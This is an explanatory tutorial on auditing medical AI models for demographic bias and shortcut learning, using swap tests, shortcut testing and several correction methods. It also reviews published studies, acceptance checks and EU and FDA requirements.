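In a swap test, the auditor changes one word in a note and runs the model again. In an insertion test, the auditor instead adds or removes an artefact in an image. Because the rest of the input stays the same, differences between patients can't explain a change in the answer.

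In an invented example, a language model rates 400 emergency notes, half about men and half about women, as urgent or not urgent. The auditor then copies each note and switches the patient's gender. The model rates the two versions differently for 60 notes. In 48 of these, it rates only the male version urgent, and in the other 12, only the female version.

The model's rating changed in 60 of 400 cases, or 15%. In 48 of those, it rated the patient urgent only as a man, and in 12 only as a woman, so it rates women urgent less often than men by (48 − 12)/400, or 9 percentage points. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a million.

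The 15% can't be interpreted without a control, because many language models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same note differently each time. The auditor therefore runs the original notes twice. If 40 answers change between those runs, the swap produced only 20 more changes than rerunning the same notes. But random changes favour neither gender, so they don't explain the split of 48 to 12.

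The table compares this model (A) with three others, also invented.

| Model | Changed after swap | Only man urgent | Only woman urgent | Changed without swap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 48 | 12 | 40 | Women are rated less urgent |
| B | 60 | 30 | 30 | 58 | No sign that the swap matters |
| C | 60 | 30 | 30 | 4 | The swap matters, but neither gender loses overall |
| D | 14 | 13 | 1 | 4 | Few changes, nearly all against women |

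An auditor looking only at the rate would judge A, B and C equally biased and D the safest. Model C is still a problem, because its answers for individual patients depend on an edit that should be irrelevant.

Real models differ in the same way. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five language models on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases, changing the patient's first name and gender together. The models rated urgency on a five-level scale. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, but rated the woman as less urgent 0.92 times as often as the man. Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating in 11.7% of pairs, and rated the woman as less urgent 1.34 times as often as the man. If every change counts towards the ratio, the net difference is just under 2% of pairs for both models, against men for Nemotron and against women for Gemini. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the most uneven ratio, rating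 the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. Yet its predictions were almost equally well calibrated for men and women when judged against hospital admissions, so a calibration check would not have revealed the problem.

### How much answers change without a swap

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites Song and colleagues, who found that six clinical models changed their answers at rates from 2.5% to 23.7% when the prompt stayed the same. One model's rate was 2.2% for decisions about moving patients to intensive care and 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs, so an auditor has to measure the rate for each task. Settings meant to remove randomness don't reliably do so; the same paper cites work in which accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs.

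Repeated runs show how much of the change is random, but not whether any small edit would have the same effect as the swap. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a paraphrase as a second control. On 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when the researchers swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they reworded one sentence. They also repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect treatment decisions. After comparison with paraphrases, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and about six would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

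Equal rates of change don't rule out bias, because the changes caused by paraphrasing may go in both directions while those caused by gender go in one. The same team used a regression to measure direction and detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

Whether the answer changes is also a crude measure when the model is confidently wrong. If the swap lowers the probability of "urgent" from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same, but the log-odds fall from 2.9 to 1.7. When the model's probabilities are available, the auditor should compare the log-odds within each pair.

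For images, the control is a similar edit that doesn't involve the suspected feature. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, compared swapped left–right markers with 1,000 random patches. An auditor who paints over a drain should also paint over an area of the same size elsewhere, and should insert drains into images with and without a pneumothorax.

### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

A swap test is difficult when the feature is the patient's age, because age affects the whole X-ray. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022; journal version 2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues instead trained many versions of a network to encode age to different degrees and checked whether the errors changed with the degree of encoding. They define a shortcut as an effect of a sensitive attribute that makes a model less fair without improving its performance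 much. This definition allows for attributes, such as age, that partly cause disease.

The researchers' main networks detected pleural effusion in the NIH chest X-rays. Each had one output for effusion and one for age, which shared all the earlier layers. During training, the researchers multiplied the age output's influence on the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor made the layers encode age more strongly, a negative factor made them discard age information, and zero gave an ordinary effusion network. They trained 125 networks, using five random starts for each of 25 factors.

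To measure how much the networks encoded age, they froze the shared layers and trained a new linear output to predict it. Predictions from ordinary effusion networks were off by an average of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years when guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age.

To measure fairness, they fitted logistic curves to show how the true-positive and false-positive rates changed with age. The average steepness of the two curves, s, is a measure of separation, with 0 meaning no steady trend. Over Δa years, the odds change by a factor of

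e^(s × Δa)

A separation of 0.02 means a change of about 22% per decade.

The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between age error and separation. A negative correlation indicates a shortcut, because networks that encode less about age are fairer. They repeated the experiment on two altered versions of the training data, one with a larger age difference between patients with and without an effusion, and one with almost none.

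| Training data | Age difference | AUROC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | Almost none | 0.883 | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |

Among networks with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, a probe would have given the same result whether the training data was balanced or biased, so encoding alone did not reveal the harm. The average separation in these networks was 0.0016, or 1.6% per decade, with balanced data and 0.0384, or 47% per decade, with biased data.

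Brown and colleagues also found a shortcut based on race in networks that detected enlarged hearts in CheXpert X-rays. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (correlation 0.47), and some of the fairer ones performed just as well.

Skin images gave a different result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those without it, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed more acne in older patients. But changing how strongly the network encoded age didn't significantly change the separation (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the errors, and suggest that acne may look different in older patients or be labelled less reliably.

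The acne correlation is close to the −0.22 in the original X-ray data, which was counted as a shortcut, so the two results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them suggest. The contrast between biased and balanced data is much stronger evidence. For another X-ray label, "abnormal", networks that encoded age more strongly were fairer, so removing age information could have made the errors more unequal.

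Shortcut testing shows whether a training procedure tends to produce a shortcut, but not how much harm one finished network does. It also requires the training data and enough computing power to train many networks. Brown and colleagues warn that the results can mislead if the factor doesn't reliably change the encoding, or if some groups are too small to measure fairness.

### Later studies disagree about encoding

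*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how strongly 3,456 networks trained on MIMIC-CXR encoded demographic attributes with how fair their predictions were. In the five combinations of diagnosis and attribute for which the paper gives figures, stronger encoding went with larger gaps in error rates between groups (correlations of 0.59 to 0.82). The networks in each comparison also had different training settings, which may have affected both the encoding and the gaps.

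Kim and colleagues found no such link for race. The average gap in AUROC between the best- and worst-served racial groups was 0.071 before they removed race from the activations and 0.070 afterwards. When they removed heart failure and atrial fibrillation instead, the gap grew to 0.079. They attribute the gap between racial groups mainly to differences in how common the findings are and how they look in each group, plus chance variation in the smaller groups.

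This result doesn't rule out that the networks use race. If a model subtracts 1 from the log-odds of disease for every Black patient, it misses more disease in that group, but the AUROC within the group stays the same. Kim and colleagues also retrained the classifier after each removal, so it could have learned to use other features instead, as a model can use wheezing when the asthma column is deleted. They also removed only linear information about race, and a more flexible probe could still recover race from what remained with an AUROC of 0.91.

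### Testing where the association is absent or reversed

Brown and colleagues also tested their ordinary effusion networks on all three versions of the X-ray data. The networks trained on biased data had the highest AUROC on biased test data but did worse on the other two versions, so their advantage was spurious.

Resampling one hospital's data changes the association between the suspected feature and the diagnosis but keeps the scanners and labelling methods the same. At a different hospital, all of these may change at once, so a fall in performance doesn't identify the cause. The association may also be the same at both hospitals, as it is for chest drains and pneumothorax. To test the effect of drains, the auditor has to assemble a reversed test set, with untreated patients who have a pneumothorax and patients whose lung has re-expanded but who still have a drain. A high rate of confident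 errors in both groups would be strong evidence that the drain drives them.

Testing a model on another dataset can also show that the training data did not cause the errors. Glocker and colleagues tested two networks on CheXpert, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. Both wrongly reported "no finding" for 23% of Black patients with a finding. The racial gap in these errors probably came from the test patients, which is consistent with the gap disappearing after the test set was resampled.

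A model's fairness at one hospital is weak evidence that it will be fair at another. In the 2024 study by Yang's team, for 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on X-rays from other sources.

### How a test can mislead

Some edits make a note unrealistic. If the auditor changes "woman" to "man" in a note about pregnancy, the model may respond to the contradiction instead of the gender. Young and Matthews excluded 22 sex-linked cases for this reason. Automated editing also introduces mistakes. *DeVisE* (2025) describes a test that changes one demographic detail or vital sign at a time in intensive-care notes. A language model first found the vital signs, and people corrected errors in about 5% of them. Changing a vital sign also helps check the test itself, because a model whose output stays the same after a dangerous fall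 in oxygen may not be processing the note properly.

An edit can also change more than one thing. When Young and Matthews swapped only the gender, instead of both the name and the gender, Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.00, while DeepSeek's was still 1.57. For Gemini, the combined swap therefore doesn't show that the gender word alone matters.

**Correlated cues can remain after an edit.** A note may still mention a hysterectomy after the auditor has changed every pronoun, so a model that relies on gender may give the same answer as before. Age can be a less obvious cue. DeepSeek's ratio fell to 1.00 when Young and Matthews removed the name, gender and age, but it was 1.25 when they left the age in. An unchanged answer shows only that the edited words didn't matter while the other cues remained.

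**Too few cases.** With 40 notes instead of 400, the same rate of change would give six changed answers, perhaps five against women and one against men. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. Even if none of the 40 answers changed, the true rate could be as high as 7%. Before the test, the auditor should therefore work out the smallest effect it could detect, especially when the suspected errors occur only in a small group of patients.

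## Correcting the model and deciding whether it can be used

When tests show that a feature drives confident errors, the right correction depends on how the fault got into the model. If the labels are wrong, adjusting the network can't supply the missing information. If the network has learned the signs of the disease but relies on a shortcut, changing its last layer may be enough.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

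| Fault | Remedy | Main argument for it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label errors | Relabel the records | Training keeps reproducing the error until the label changes | Readers with better evidence than the original labellers |
| Proxy label | Change the target | A new target removed most of the measured bias of the health-cost program | A measurement closer to the true outcome |
| Too few patients in a group | Collect more of them | A model can't learn a pattern from patients it has never seen | Time, and often other hospitals |
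| Leakage | Remove or mask the input and retrain | The information won't be available, or won't be useful, when doctors need the prediction | Reliable timestamps and a search for related inputs |
| Shortcut | Reweight groups, retrain the last layer or suppress the concept | The developer can keep the existing data | Labels showing which patients have the cue |
| Probabilities too high or too low | Recalibrate | The model itself stays the same | Recorded outcomes from the hospital that will use the model |

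In an additive model, a developer can also edit the faulty curve directly.

Label errors should be corrected before removing shortcuts. Some methods for removing shortcuts give more weight to patients whose predictions contradict their labels, and these include patients with wrong labels. If doctors have recorded a rare subtype as healthy, such a method could make the network more likely to classify it as healthy.

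Most of these methods sort patients by both diagnosis and cue. For a pneumothorax model, this gives four groups: patients with both a pneumothorax and a chest drain, only the pneumothorax, only the drain, or neither. Standard training minimises the average loss, so the large groups, where drain and diagnosis match, have the most influence.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network can recognise the signs of a disease but give them too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed the same problem with photographs of land birds and water birds. In the training images, 95% of the birds had a matching background of land or water. The network's accuracy was 73.8% in its worst group, the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. Replacing the test backgrounds with plain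 grey raised this to 93.7%. For a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds, the same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

Both networks had first been trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, which may have taught them to recognise birds. But the team found similar results in networks trained from scratch on images with a simple picture above a more complex one. These networks usually learned the complex picture too, even when they relied on the simple one. The main exception was when the simple picture predicted the label perfectly and the complex picture posed a much harder task, telling cars from trucks.

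Last-layer retraining makes use of these neglected features:

1. Before training the network, set aside some patients and record whether each has the cue.
2. Choose equal numbers from every group, so that the cue no longer predicts the diagnosis.
3. Run these patients through the trained network and save the activations that reach the last layer.
4. Fit a new last layer to these activations, which amounts to logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.
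5. Test the corrected network on other patients, group by group.

The patients should be new to the network because it may already classify all its training patients correctly. The slope of the loss, p − y, is then close to zero, so training barely changes the last layer's weights. The size of the smallest group also limits how much data the developer can use. If there are four groups and the smallest has eight patients, taking equal numbers from each leaves only 32 patients.

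Half of the patients in the balanced set have the disease. Where the disease is rarer, the retrained model's probabilities will be too high until the developer applies the log-odds correction for resampled data.

### Reweighting the groups

Group reweighting trains the whole network and changes how much each patient counts, so that the disease is equally common with and without the cue. In the two-hospital example, 30% of patients at hospital A and 3% at hospital B had pneumonia. A developer can multiply the loss by 0.03/0.30 = 0.1 for A's patients with pneumonia and by 0.97/0.70 = 1.39 for its other patients. The weighted prevalence at A is then 3%, so the look of its scanner no longer predicts pneumonia. The drawback is that each pneumonia patient at A counts only a tenth as much as before.

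Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define its aim as finding the network weights θ that minimise

max over groups g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in group g. The algorithm gives more weight to groups with a high loss, updates the network and repeats. It needs a group label for every training patient, but not for new patients.

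Group DRO needs strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the network can fit its training data. Without them, a large network can memorise every patient, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves the algorithm nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues showed this by training a network to recognise blond hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men.

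| Training | Penalty on large weights | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Usual | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | Usual | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Standard | Strong | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO | Strong | 93.5% | 86.7% |

Combining Group DRO with the strong penalty more than doubled accuracy on the worst group and lowered average accuracy by about two percentage points. Neither method helped the worst group when used alone.

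Models also tend to do worse on new data than on training data for small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training patients in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. This adds 0.35C for a group of 8 patients and 0.05C for a group of 392.

### Suppressing the cue or separating it from the disease

Concept suppression changes how the network represents or uses the cue. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, the methods from the Reveal2Revise experiments, both start from a concept vector. Delzer and Bender advise calculating this vector from patients with the same diagnosis, because otherwise it also captures the disease. If the developer trains the network further with P-ClArC in place, the layers before the correction must stay frozen, or the network may learn to represent the cue in another direction.

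Feature disentanglement tries to separate the cue from the disease during training. The network's final internal representation has two parts: z₁, which predicts the disease, and z₂, which predicts the cue. Training minimises

classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures the statistical dependence between the two parts and λ sets how much it counts. Common choices for D are mutual information and distance correlation, which can both detect non-linear relationships. A related method, adversarial training, uses a single representation and penalises the network whenever a second classifier can predict the cue from it.

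### Rebalancing compared with disentanglement

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared these methods with simply oversampling the rare groups. One task was to detect pleural effusion in CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue. Another was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with a noise pattern that the researchers had added as the cue. The cue agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The table gives the AUROC on test images in which the researchers had removed or reversed this association.

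| Method | X-rays, removed | X-rays, reversed | Eye scans, removed | Eye scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

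Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine rebalancing with disentanglement. On the X-rays, however, the combination did no better than rebalancing alone, because the difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is much smaller than the variation between training runs. The combination had a clearer advantage on the eye scans, where the cue was artificial.

Disentanglement removed more information about the cue than rebalancing did. In the X-ray networks, a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from z₁ with 85% accuracy after standard training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after the combined method, where 50% is chance. Rebalancing and the combined method had almost the same AUROC, so the information about sex that remained after rebalancing seems to have done little harm. Training on the X-rays took 2 minutes with rebalancing, 3 with the combined method and 52 with mutual information.

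How much any correction helped depended on the strength of the shortcut. On the X-rays, several methods helped when the association was 70% to 85%, but in a similar test with handwritten digits, no method helped substantially until it exceeded 85%. The study didn't measure calibration, so it can't show whether the corrected models make fewer confident errors.

### When the smallest group has eight images

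Delzer and Bender tested corrections with far less data. They used nine versions of five image collections, and in eight of those versions the smallest group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. They applied every method to the same faulty networks.

Another method tested, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It uses an image generator to alter each image until the network changes its diagnosis. An expert then judges whether the disease itself has changed. If only the cue has changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original diagnosis, which gives the rare groups more examples.

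The table shows the results for the medical collections. The first figure is the average of the four groups' accuracies, and the second is the accuracy in the worst group. The tissue images come from two hospitals with different colour casts. In version 1, nearly all the images from each hospital shared one diagnosis; in version 2, this was true of only one hospital. In the ovarian follicle images, the cue was the follicle's size.

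| Method | Tissue, version 1 | Tissue, version 2 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55% / 9% | 75% / 42% | 73% / 48% |
| Last-layer retraining | 63% / 23% | 82% / 61% | 83% / 71% |
| Group DRO | 73% / 54% | 81% / 76% | 79% / 67% |
| P-ClArC | 72% / 63% | 82% / 65% | 77% / 67% |
| RR-ClArC | 81% / 69% | 75% / 55% | 80% / 67% |
| CFKD | 79% / 46% | 75% / 36% | 84% / 67% |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine tests, but the comparison favours it in one respect. Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a network trained on a balanced version of the data, which the other methods didn't have. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent test would be useful.

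Last-layer retraining had the opposite disadvantage. To give all methods the same data, Delzer and Bender reused training images instead of setting new ones aside. In most tests, the network already classified all 32 correctly, so retraining had little to correct. The method came second on the follicle collection, which had 93 training images in its smallest group.

The tiny validation groups also made it hard to choose the best settings. With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a network that guesses will get both right a quarter of the time. On the follicle images, the chosen version of P-ClArC reached 76.6% on the test set, while another version would have reached 81.1%.

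### Recalibrating patients with and without the cue

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, propose correcting the output and leaving the network alone. If pneumothorax is common among training patients with a drain and rare among the rest, the network learns a different starting probability for each. Their method converts both to a common prevalence:

corrected log-odds = model log-odds + ln[π*/(1 − π*)] − ln[π_g/(1 − π_g)]

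Here π_g is the training prevalence among patients with the same cue value, and π* is the common prevalence. In the two-hospital example, π_g is 30% for scans from A's scanner. Setting π* to 3% subtracts 2.6 from the log-odds, which corrects the prediction at hospital C from 81% to 24%. In their experiments, Kina and Petersen fitted a more flexible calibration curve for each cue value. They used validation patients and gave those with the disease the same total weight as those without it.

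They trained on 2,307 CheXpert images in which drain status matched the diagnosis for 75% of patients. The test set had 25 images from each of the four groups. They calculated one AUROC for patients whose drain status matched the diagnosis and another for patients whose drain status did not. DenseNet is an ordinary image network, and MedImageInsight is a large pretrained medical network whose inner layers stayed frozen.

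| Network and correction | Drain agrees | Drain contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, none | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| DenseNet, last-layer retraining | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| DenseNet, group recalibration | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedImageInsight, none | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| MedImageInsight, last-layer retraining | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| MedImageInsight, group recalibration | 0.73 | 0.90 |

An AUROC of 0.23 means the uncorrected DenseNet usually ranked a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax above a patient with a pneumothorax but no drain. Recalibration doesn't change the order of patients with the same drain status, so the improvement came from shifting those with a drain relative to those without. The network must therefore have learned some real signs of pneumothorax. For MedImageInsight, the correction probably went too far, because the model then did much better when the drain contradicted the diagnosis than when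 it agreed.

With 25 patients in each group, an AUROC of 0.73 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.87. The improvement from 0.23 is clear, but smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. For CheXpert, Kina and Petersen used a drain classifier with an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images and kept only the images it classified with the most confidence. A hospital would have to handle the less certain ones too. If the software misidentified the scanner in the two-hospital example, the estimated odds of pneumonia would be wrong by a factor of 14.

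### Why the comparisons disagree

Müller and Berens recommend changing the network's internal representation. Kina and Petersen argue that the representation is often good enough and that the fault lies in the final classification step. Delzer and Bender found that last-layer retraining, which relies on the same idea, usually achieved little.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the experiments. Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on very few images, most of which the network had already learned. Kina and Petersen compared last-layer retraining with a method that receives extra information about each new patient. Müller and Berens didn't test last-layer retraining. The strength of the association also varied, from 75% in the drain study to 98% in Delzer and Bender's strongest tests.

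Nearly all the methods need labels for the cue.

| Method | Patients who need a cue label | Needed for new patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Group reweighting and Group DRO | All training and validation patients | No |
| Feature disentanglement | All training patients | No |
| Last-layer retraining | A balanced set and the validation patients | No |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | A representative sample | No |
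| Group recalibration | The patients used for recalibration | Yes |
| CFKD | None, but an expert must judge the altered images | No |

Software can't reliably supply these labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them by clustering heatmaps, but got usable labels for only five of the nine versions. In the worst case, only 20% of the images that the clustering placed in a rare group had the right cue label.

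When the cue is recorded and every group has enough patients, rebalancing is the best method to try first, because it is simple and matched more complex methods on real X-rays. If retraining the whole network is impractical, a developer can retrain only the last layer on data from new patients. Group recalibration suits cues that the hospital always knows, such as which scanner it used.

### How a correction can fail

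A model corrected for one cue may switch to another. Müller and Berens warn of this, citing the COVID-19 networks, which could use several redundant shortcuts. In the tissue images, Delzer and Bender found a black bar that appeared only in healthy samples from one hospital, so a network could use it even after a correction for colour. Balancing the diagnoses within each hospital protects against all cues that merely reveal the hospital, while suppressing the colour removes only one. But balancing by hospital wouldn't protect against a cue that differs between departments.

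**Correcting the model may lower its accuracy on another group.** On one version of the celebrity photographs, last-layer retraining raised average group accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%. On version 2 of the tissue images, CFKD left the average unchanged, while worst-group accuracy fell from 42% to 36%. Such losses can be missed if only the average is checked, even when it weights every group equally.

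**Correcting the model may lower its overall performance because the shortcut had inflated it.** The DenseNet's AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73 among patients whose drain status agreed with the diagnosis. The original figure largely measured how well the network recognised drains, so the fall doesn't mean the network became worse at detecting pneumothorax.

Test data without the association can help distinguish such a fall from real damage. If a corrected model does worse on the original test data but better on data without the association, it has probably lost only the shortcut. In the study by Müller and Berens, one disentanglement method's AUROC on the X-rays fell from 0.79 to 0.74 on both kinds of test data, so the correction had probably damaged useful features.

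### The acceptance check

The hospital should set its limits before anyone sees the test results, so that a developer can't adjust them to fit the model. It should also use the final test patients only once. If every version of a model has a true confident-error rate of 3%, each version has about a 5% chance of making no such errors in a test of 100 patients. A developer who tries 20 versions, each on a different 100 patients, has a 62% chance that at least one will make no confident errors.

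The check has four parts:

- **Repeat the weighting analysis.** The auditor recalculates the weights, attributions or internal features, and repeats the swap or insertion test that exposed the fault. This should include related cues. A lower internal sensitivity score isn't enough, as the Reveal2Revise experiments showed.
- **Test at outside sites.** At least one should differ from the training hospitals in the suspected cue. For a cue that is the same everywhere, such as a chest drain, the auditor also needs a reversed test set.
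- **Report calibration by group.** The report should give the calibration intercept and slope for each patient group and for patients with and without the cue. This is especially important after rebalancing, which can distort the probabilities.
- **Count the confident errors by group.** The report should give the number of errors above 0.9, the number of patients and the upper limit of the confidence interval, and list missed disease separately from false alarms.

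All four depend on trustworthy outcomes, so they can't reveal diagnoses that every site misses.

Small tests can easily miss confident errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 100 patients gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a test finds no confident errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. When there are no errors, dividing 3 by the number of patients approximates this upper limit. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 patients without a confident error, and ruling out 0.1% takes almost 3,000. If the auditor finds one confident error in 100 patients, the upper limit rises to 4.7%.

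These numbers apply to each group separately, so showing a rate below 1% in each of four groups takes about 1,200 patients, even if the model makes no confident errors. These must be different people, since 100 scans of 20 patients provide less evidence than 100 scans of 100 patients. The report must state whether the rate refers to all patients or only to confident predictions. In the brain-tumour study, 15 of 435 confident predictions were wrong. At that error rate, a test of 50 confident predictions would have a 17% chance of finding no errors.

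If a group is too small to test the model on, good results in other groups don't show that the model is safe for it. The hospital can run the model without showing its predictions to doctors until it has enough outcomes from that group, or it can exclude the group from the model's approved use.

### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data for the AI systems it classes as high-risk to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Their instructions for use must also describe performance for specific groups of people where appropriate. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

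The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The draft recommends that manufacturers explain how well their data represent the intended patients and report performance by subgroup. Neither the Act nor the draft sets a maximum rate of confident errors, so developers and hospitals have to choose and justify their own limit.
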